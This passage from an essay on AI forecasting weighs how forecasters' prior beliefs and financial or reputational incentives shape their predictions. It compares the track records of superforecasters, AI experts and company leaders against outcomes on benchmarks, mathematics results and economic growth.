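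The same evidence is much stronger on the narrower question of when AI will outperform human researchers. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the *AI 2027* group now thought this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. The evidence is stronger here because METR measured almost exactly what they were forecasting, while a forecast of GDP also depends on factories, hospitals and customers.

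Starting beliefs depend on which history people consider relevant. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for well over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers, so an economist has good reason to find 15 percent growth extraordinary. People who expect explosive growth often look further back. For most of history the world economy grew at a tiny fraction of today's rate, so the growth rate has jumped at least once.

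AI researchers have also spent years being surprised by how fast the technology advances. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in a comment on the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* that AI kept advancing faster than expected, however often Chan updated those expectations. Someone with that experience will naturally distrust a forecast that progress is about to slow. An economist who has watched several celebrated technologies barely affect productivity will distrust the opposite forecast for much the same reason.

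### Money, reputation and surroundings

AI companies have an interest in persuading people that AI will transform the economy. That belief helps them raise money and recruit staff, and many employees own shares whose value depends on it. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that leading companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and therefore have to manage investors' expectations. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the forecasts are right. A company might also invest heavily just because it fears falling behind a competitor.

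Self-interest doesn't explain everything these employees do. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. If governments used those methods to slow research, the signatories' own companies would be among the first to lose money. However, the signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and warning about AI's power could also help advertise their companies' products.

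Skeptics have incentives too. A critic famous for saying that AI is overhyped would lose readers and invitations by admitting that it isn't, and a professor may be reluctant to concede that a rival method worked. Economists also risk ridicule if they make forecasts that sound wild. In the Epoch AI podcast episode *AI in 2040*, one speaker expected economists to call the forecasters "insane" for saying that growth could reach 10 percent a year. A forecast of 2.5 percent carries little of that risk, even if it is badly wrong. Marcus and Moll have reduced this problem somewhat by betting money on their views.

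Independent institutes face these pressures too. Coefficient Giving, which has long been concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, has funded both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Their work warrants the same caution as that of a company or a well-known critic, though the funding doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving influenced their results.

Moll and Imas think unrealistic growth forecasts come mainly from an innocent mistake, and less from motivated reasoning or the appeal of elegant growth mathematics. People may extrapolate from what they see around them to the rest of the economy. An engineer whose company lets agents write most of its code sees work change completely within a year, and can easily forget how small a part of the economy software is. The same mistake can make people too cautious. A doctor whose hospital still uses fax machines may underestimate how fast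 AI is changing a software company.

Showing that someone has a motive doesn't refute what they say. If an Anthropic employee argues that robots could remove the shortage of labor, the argument depends on whether robots can do the work, and it would be just as strong if Acemoglu had made it. The scenarios Korinek wrote with Suh appeared in 2024, two years before his paper for the Anthropic Institute, and that later paper's publisher is not evidence of an error in them.

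Motives matter when listeners have to take someone's word for something. If an executive would predict AGI soon whether or not it was near, the prediction gives listeners no information about whether it is. A statement against the speaker's interests is stronger evidence. Moll and Imas make good use of such evidence when they point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario.

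### Whose forecasts came true

Track records are a better guide than motives, at least on questions that have been answered. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders said would take six months generally took six to 18 months.

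The table combines examples from Todd with the results of a survey that Epoch AI reviewed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
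| Cybench (hacking challenges), end of 2025 | 62%, survey median | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88%, survey median | 81% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | Passed in April 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054, median AI researcher | 2026 |

The most striking miss was the mathematics forecast, from a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers about problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years later, in September 2026. Todd did no better, giving such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

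The people in Epoch AI's survey predicted the 2025 benchmarks much better. But they were an unusual group, whose median date for AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They also had to look only one year ahead. Even so, they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

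Some bold forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. For example, they had expected a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75 percent of the scenario's speed.

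Famous predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The four misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would soon write 90 percent of code. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. It also counts forecasts that come true late as misses, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The annual State of AI Report provides a broader record. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of its own forecasts, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

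In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute examined the questions that had already come due and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. On AI, both groups had greatly underestimated progress, but the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters. Across four AI benchmarks, the AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters. For an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

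These results are a good reason to give AI experts more weight than superforecasters on what AI will be able to do in the next few years. They are a much weaker reason to do so on growth. Predicting a FrontierMath score requires knowledge of how models improve, while predicting GDP also requires knowing how quickly firms reorganize and what people will buy. Revenue falls between the two, because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for but not how much more they produce with it.

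Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This doesn't favor either side, because Acemoglu and *AI 2027* both expected this too. The tournament's growth question could resolve in favor of the AI experts in any year when the world economy grows by more than 15 percent, but it can't resolve in the superforecasters' favor before 2100.
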